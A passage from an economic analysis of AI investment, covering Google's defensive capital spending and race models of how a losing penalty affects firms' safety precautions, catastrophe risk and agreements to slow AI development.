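| Only capacity for Google's own use | 1,330 | 100 | 8 points |
| Own use, three years, half at risk | 670 | 300 | 45 points |

The margin on search matters least, because although Google doesn't report it, assuming 41% instead of 25% changes the answer by only eight points. The share of search profit at risk matters far more. Permanently losing a tenth of that profit to a rival would cost Google less than Alphabet's capital spending in a single year, so if that is the worst Google fears, defence can't explain the budget.

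The number of years matters almost as much, because Google has to keep spending to protect search. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows analysts' forecasts above $1 trillion a year for the largest companies together from 2027 to 2030. But counting every dollar Google spends as a cost of defence overstates that cost, because equipment bought this year will still be useful in later years, and Google could use or rent out some of it even if search collapsed.

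The losing penalty could be large enough to explain a budget of this size. In the lottery-style contest, two equally capable firms that each have $1.33 trillion at stake would each spend a quarter of it, or about $330 billion, enough to pay for a little over three years of Google's own-use capacity at the 2026 rate. With half as much at stake, each firm's spending would cover less than two years. Whether the penalty does explain the budget depends on how likely Google thought a severe loss was and how much it thought the spending would reduce that chance.

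Google's spending on its own AI, about $100 billion, is also slightly above one year's threatened search profit of $89 billion. In the multi-stage races, a trailing firm would pay at most one period's threatened profit to avoid defeat in the current stage. That limit applies only if the firm is one stage from losing, the higher spender always wins, and drawing level would be worth no more than losing. The last condition holds when the rival is equally capable and has as much to gain and lose.

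Google doesn't meet these conditions in 2026, because it has already caught up. It came closer to meeting them in 2023 and 2024, though its rivals had much less existing profit at stake. Search revenue was $175 billion in 2023 and $198 billion in 2024, so profit at the assumed margin was about $61 billion and $69 billion. Alphabet's total capital spending, including cloud, was $32 billion and $53 billion. Google therefore stayed within the limit while it was behind and exceeded it only after catching up. This is consistent with the models, but a company with growing cloud sales and no fear of losing search could have spent the same amounts.

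### The claim that underinvesting is riskier

Pichai and Zuckerberg both said that spending too little on AI was a bigger risk than spending too much. Whether that justifies a particular budget depends on probabilities that neither has given. Let q be the chance that the company will need the extra capacity, U the cost of not having it, and O the cost of building it unnecessarily. The company should build if

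qU > (1 − q)O.

Suppose building unnecessarily would waste $200 billion (O). If the chance of needing the capacity is one in two, building is worthwhile only if the cost of being without it (U) is more than $200 billion. If the chance is one in ten, U has to exceed $1.8 trillion, and at one in a hundred, almost $20 trillion. An executive's belief that U is larger than O is therefore not enough to justify building, unless the firm is about as likely to need the capacity as not.

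If nobody puts a limit on U, the argument can justify any budget, so it can't help a firm decide where to stop. Even a tiny chance of an unlimited loss outweighs $200 billion, and it also outweighs $400 billion. Pascal's wager has the same structure, with an infinite reward that justifies any finite sacrifice.

Shareholders can't lose more than their company is worth, which limits how much spending a purely defensive argument can justify. After the October fall, Alphabet was worth about $3.3 trillion. Risking $200 billion to save all of that makes sense only if the chance of needing the capacity is above about 6%. The profits a company might fail to gain from future inventions have no similar limit, so Zuckerberg's version of the argument, which was about missing new products and value, is harder to check than a fear of losing advertising revenue.

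The claim also tends to be about whether to invest at all, while boards usually choose between larger and smaller budgets. Google might well lose its search business if it abandoned AI, but that doesn't mean it would lose it by spending $150 billion instead of $200 billion. In the basic case above, the last $50 billion pays for itself as defence only if it lowers the chance of total loss by almost four percentage points.

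Overbuilding has also become riskier since Pichai made his remark in July 2024. Alphabet spent $53 billion that year, all from its own cash flow. It has since promised to buy $924.4 billion of equipment, energy and other supplies over the coming years. In June 2026 it raised $84.8 billion by selling shares, including $10 billion to Berkshire Hathaway (Gerut 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*).

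Pichai's reassurance that Google could find other uses for spare capacity is also weakest if demand for AI disappoints, because Microsoft, Amazon and Meta would then have spare data centres too. Rental prices would fall, and Google would recover much less than if it alone had built too much.

When an analyst asked Pichai in February 2026 what worried him, he named computing capacity and the shortages of power, land and supplies that limited it (Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026)). By then, underinvesting seemed to risk having to turn customers away at least as much as losing search.

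### Other explanations and how to separate them

Founder control, cheap capital and past commitments could each produce high spending without a large losing penalty. Zuckerberg can outvote Meta's other shareholders, and Alphabet's founders hold about half of its votes, but Microsoft and Amazon also increased their spending and have no controlling shareholder. Investors have been eager to lend. Platformonomics notes that buyers sought ten times as much of Alphabet's 100-year bond as the company offered. Once a company has signed long contracts for chips and electricity, its spending next year partly reflects what it believed when it signed. Managers may also continue a project because of what they have already spent, as some participants did in the contest experiments.

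Companies could settle much of this question by reporting capital spending separately for cloud customers, existing products and new products, as Amazon already does in part. If the losing penalty matters, spending on existing products should rise when rivals take users from them, even if cloud demand stays the same. If cloud demand drives the total, a fall in new cloud contracts should quickly reduce spending, apart from purchases companies have already committed to. Researchers could test the role of past commitments by comparing the purchase contracts a company signs after bad news with the payments it makes under old ones.

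Internal forecasts would be even more useful. A board paper that justified a data centre by comparing forecast search revenue with and without it would show how large a loss Google expected to avoid. Kevin Scott's 2019 email became public through a court case, and later cases may bring out similar documents.

The renewal of Apple's agreement with Google may also provide a natural test. If Google asked for a much higher price and Apple responded by building its own data centres and models, this would suggest that Apple had held back because the agreement was a cheaper defence. If Apple still didn't build them, it would probably be because it believes it has less to lose than its iPhone revenue suggests, or that it is too far behind for spending to help.

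## What the losing penalty does to safety and to agreements to slow down

Fear of losing can make a firm less careful as well as more willing to spend. Testing a new model and making it safe take time, which a rival may use to get ahead. If powerful AI could cause a disaster that ruins every firm, each firm has to weigh that danger against the cost of coming second.

### How a worse loss lowers safety

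*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

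A team gets 1 if it wins with a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a safe AI, where e is the team's enmity. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Enmity is therefore the team's stake as a fraction of the difference in value between winning safely and disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all n teams choose the same safety level. If one team lowers its level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Beating a rival is worth e if the AI is safe, so the extra chance is worth εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

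s = μ / (en),

or the team chooses complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams and μ = 1, both are completely safe at an enmity of 0.5. At an enmity of 1, the safety level is 0.5 and there is an even chance of disaster.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team wins, but the runner-up limits how careful the leader can be. To overtake a leader that is ahead by Δ and has safety level s, the runner-up has to lower its own safety level to s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of s − Δ. Letting the leader win gives it (1 − e)s, where e is the level of enmity. The leader can therefore keep the runner-up from trying to overtake it only if s is no higher than Δ/e. With a gap of 0.3, this limit is 0.6 at an enmity of 0.5 and 0.3 at an enmity of 1.

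The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams with μ = 1, including the case where each team knows only its own capability.

| Enmity | Disaster risk if teams know no capabilities | If each knows its own | If each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 62% | 56% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

Greater enmity raises the risk in every column. More knowledge also raises it, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to skimp on safety. The risk falls if capability matters more relative to safety precautions. With μ = 2 and an enmity of 1, the three figures become 0%, 33% and 42%. Adding teams usually raises the risk. With five teams that know nothing, μ = 1 and an enmity of 1, it is 80%.

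Later work has qualified the result about knowledge. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* shows that disclosure can raise or lower risk, and that it can lower risk when teams discover they are far apart and so compete less. *Information in risky technology races* suggests that public knowledge of capabilities helps at least in the early, uncertain stages of development, but warns against relying on any single model.

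We can apply enmity to companies by comparing what each would be worth after a win, a loss and a disaster. Suppose an incumbent is worth 100 now and would be worth 160 after a win and nothing after a disaster. If a rival's victory left its value unchanged, its enmity would be 60/160, or about 0.38. A losing penalty of 60 would raise its enmity to 0.75, and a penalty of 100 would raise it to 1.

A newcomer with no existing business gets nothing if a rival wins and nothing after a disaster, so its enmity is 1 however large the prize. On profit alone, it has as much reason to cut corners as an incumbent that would lose everything if a rival won. Existing profits that would survive a rival's victory make a firm more careful, and the losing penalty weakens that effect. The people who run either company may also care about a disaster for reasons other than profit.

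### An 18-month race and a 69-month rule

Li Gan's model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* estimates how much competition speeds up development. Three labs each divide their computing power among improving their AI, making it safer and serving customers. The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

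When the labs race, they put half their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months and have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. A common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff would cut capability research to 0.06% of their computing power. The race would then take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

Gan explains the gap by asking how much safer another month of delay must make the labs before they accept it. The measure is cumulative hazard, which adds up the monthly rate of catastrophe over the whole period. A racing lab accepts the delay only if it reduces cumulative hazard by at least

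Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25%, a κ of 7.5% and a prize share of one half, this comes to about 8.3 percentage points. Under the common rule, 0.25 points is enough. Of the difference, 0.5 points arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds, and 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize.

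Removing the contest would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, closing 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. But if each lab first had to count all the danger from its own research, that alone would reduce the chance to 33%, and removing the contest would then close only 39% of the original gap. The average of these two shares is 65%, or 44% if racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%.

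The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that racing labs would put half their computing power into research. The model therefore doesn't independently predict an 18-month race. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no value of κ produces that research share, because the labs would go faster than that even without a contest. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%, but these don't assume a race at full speed.

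In Gan's model, every surviving lab keeps a business of a fixed value, and the winner also gets the prize. A loser doesn't get the prize but never ends up with less than zero. Whether it has suffered a losing penalty depends on what it was worth beforehand, which the model doesn't specify.

The table uses the formula to show what a penalty would do. Suppose each lab starts with a business worth 10 and the winner ends up with 40. The losers either keep their 10, lose half of it, or each receive 5 from the winner.

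| | Winner ends with | Each loser ends with | Prize share | Length of race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing penalty of 5 | 40 | 5 | 0.70 | 14.6 months | 81% |
| No penalty | 40 | 10 | 0.50 | 18 months | 75% |
| Winner compensates losers | 30 | 15 | 0.25 | 29 months | 49% |

In the model, the penalty for losing pushes research to its 95% limit, so the race can't speed up much further. Compensation has a larger effect because it reduces both the reward for winning and the penalty for losing.

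### When firms stop together

A penalty for losing doesn't always make firms race harder. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms whose progress raises the rate of disaster. Stopping is permanent, and the danger ends once both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the proportional gain in profit from further progress would no longer exceed the disaster rate, even if the rival stood still.

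Competition for market share raises this ceiling. In one of their examples, the value of the market grows by about 30% with each unit of progress. If the firms always split the market evenly, the ceiling is the point where the disaster rate reaches 0.3 per period. If the firm with better technology gets a larger share, the ceiling can rise to the point where the rate reaches 0.8. If stopping first puts a firm at a large disadvantage, both firms may also continue to the ceiling.

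In another example, a rival's progress reduces a firm's profit at a constant proportional rate, whether or not the firm keeps developing. Faster erosion of profit then makes restraint easier. Firms learn that a rival has stopped only after a delay, and with the paper's numbers, racing forever can sustain itself if that delay averages more than 15 periods. If the erosion rate doubles from 0.25 to 0.5, the limit under the formula rises to 20 periods, so firms can tolerate a longer delay.

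The two examples differ in whether going faster helps a firm avoid the loss. A penalty gives the firm a reason to race if speed wins back customers, but a reason to want both firms to stop if only the rival's restraint can prevent the loss. An AI incumbent probably faces a mix of these situations, because a better product would keep some of its users but rivals' progress would still reduce what it could charge.

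*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, also by Fudenberg and Koh, models firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, and danger arises only when the most capable AI is ahead of it. At low levels of danger, racing is the only equilibrium of the main kind they study. At intermediate levels, firms may either race or keep pace with safety research. At high levels, keeping pace is still an equilibrium, but racing at every point is not.

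Suppose that a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2, its rival's progress reduces it at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. If the disaster rate is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety, restraint becomes possible once that rate reaches 0.5, and racing can no longer be sustained above 1. If the rival's progress instead reduces profit at a rate of 1.5, the first threshold falls to 0.25 but the second stays at 1. A larger loss from a rival's progress therefore makes cooperation possible at lower disaster rates but does not ensure that firms will cooperate.

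Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm can build a lead with unreleased models before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could help by revealing progress earlier. Their result differs from Armstrong's because the firms in their model can respond to what they see, while Armstrong's teams choose a safety level only once. Distrust also makes restraint harder. In *Racing to Ruin*, every equilibrium ends in disaster if firms think it sufficiently likely that a rival will never stop.

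### Who gains from slowing down

A firm that slows down alone is more likely to lose. In Gan's model, if one lab adopts the 0.06% research share, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as a common rule would bring. The model's formulas imply that the restrained lab finishes about four years after its rivals and that its chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to about 1%.

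With the earlier values of 40 for the winner and 10 for each loser, a lab can expect about 4.8 from racing, after allowing for catastrophe and discounting. It can expect 3.8 from slowing down alone and 16 under a common rule. Even a lab that thinks only of its own profit would welcome the rule, but it wouldn't slow down first.

A rule that slows the race could be worth more to an incumbent than to a newcomer. Suppose each has an even chance of winning a prize worth 100 when the race ends, and the incumbent also earns 20 a year from existing business that it would lose if a rival won. At a discount rate of 10%, extending the race from 18 months to 69 costs each firm about 14 because the prize arrives later. But the incumbent can also expect to keep about 30 in existing profits that it would otherwise have lost. Leaving aside the danger of catastrophe, the incumbent gains about 16 from the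 rule, while the newcomer loses about 14.

This advantage shrinks if existing AI is good enough to take the incumbent's customers. Under Gan's rule, labs move computing power from research to serving customers, which could help a newcomer sell the chatbot it already has. The policy institute IFP also notes that automated AI research, even if it is deliberately paced, might improve capabilities much faster than they improve today. An incumbent would then get less extra time than the example suggests.

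### What the companies said and signed

The most prominent call for a slowdown came from a newcomer, Anthropic. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing AI development to give safety research and institutions time to catch up. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon supported him. If protecting old profits were the main reason to support a slowdown, we would expect Google and Meta to be keener than OpenAI and Anthropic.

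Meta's Mark Zuckerberg took a different public line from the other incumbent. When he signed a White House accord on AI that month, he spoke about audits and the need for public confidence in the technology, as Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports. He had favoured building faster in his August essay.

A company's position in the race may explain its stance on a slowdown better than its old profits do. A rule that slows everyone equally preserves the current order, which suits the leaders better than a company trying to catch up. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were near the front, while Meta had only just begun to release models it considered competitive with theirs. Musk's support fits this explanation less well, and a handful of executives is too few to test it properly.

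A firm also gives up little by supporting a slowdown until someone imposes one. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed that this would be better, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement", as Fudenberg and Koh recount. Both answers match the models, but we can't tell from them whether the executives mainly feared a disaster or a rival.

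The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September 2026, signed by Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. It therefore does not protect any firm by binding its rivals to the same rule.

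The accord contains no penalties and no limit on speed. A firm could sign it without losing ground to rivals, so the signatures don't show who would accept a real slowdown. The text allows for later laws, but turning its four commitments into law would still leave each firm free to choose its pace.

Audits could still reduce the danger by making firms work harder on safety. In Gan's model, if every lab had to raise safety research from 5% of its computing power to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. The labs would offset part of the benefit by doing more capability research. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4%. Auditors could also give rivals early evidence of one another's progress, but the accord doesn't require companies to publish the audit results.

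### Making defeat less costly

Governments could also reduce the pressure to race by reducing the losing penalty. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams share technology, merge or agree on common aims. Licensing is a milder form of sharing. If a licence to the winner's model reduced the incumbent's losing penalty from 60 to 20, the incumbent's enmity would fall from 0.75 to 0.5. In the race between two teams where neither knows its own or its rival's capability, the same fall in enmity would cut the risk of disaster from 33% to zero.

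A licence affects how firms behave during the race only if they expect to get one. In the licensing models, a winner has least reason to license when the losing penalty is largest, so a government might have to guarantee access in advance and set the terms. A leader could also offer a laggard technology now in return for restraint, and the laggard could race again if the leader broke its promise.

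Gan found that if each lab published every capability finding immediately, labs would slow to the pace they would keep under the common rule, because none could get ahead. In practice, labs would publish late or keep some research private, and foreign competitors could also use the results. In Armstrong's model, bringing rivals closer together can also make them cut corners if they still compete for a prize.

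These policies can weaken competition. Like easy copying, guaranteed access gives firms less reason to do their own research, which may slow useful work along with dangerous work. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms may delay entry to learn from rivals' experiments. They also find that a race to deploy too early becomes more likely when firms' technologies are more alike, as they would be if everyone licensed the same model.

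Mergers pose the clearest risk for customers, who would have fewer suppliers to choose from. But *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that consolidation can sometimes improve welfare. In its model, firms in a large enough market race to build artificial general intelligence even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them. Having fewer competitors could then prevent some of the damage, but a government would need to be confident that the danger was large enough to justify higher prices or less choice.

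Cooperation short of a merger also raises questions under competition law. The accord's signatories plan to meet regularly to set safety standards, and rivals could use such meetings to agree on prices or output. Gan argues for treating rules on research speed and safety differently from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption from competition law would be harmless.

Access rules can preserve some of the competition that a decisive victory would destroy. For example, if Google could license a winning model from OpenAI, the two could still compete for users of search and assistants. OpenAI would gain less from developing the model, but customers would have more choice.

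The cost would fall mainly on newcomers, who rely on the prize to repay their investors. A government could make the exchange more even by requiring incumbents to share something as well. For example, Judge Mehta ordered Google to give qualified competitors some of its search data, which makes it easier for newcomers to enter the market Google is defending.
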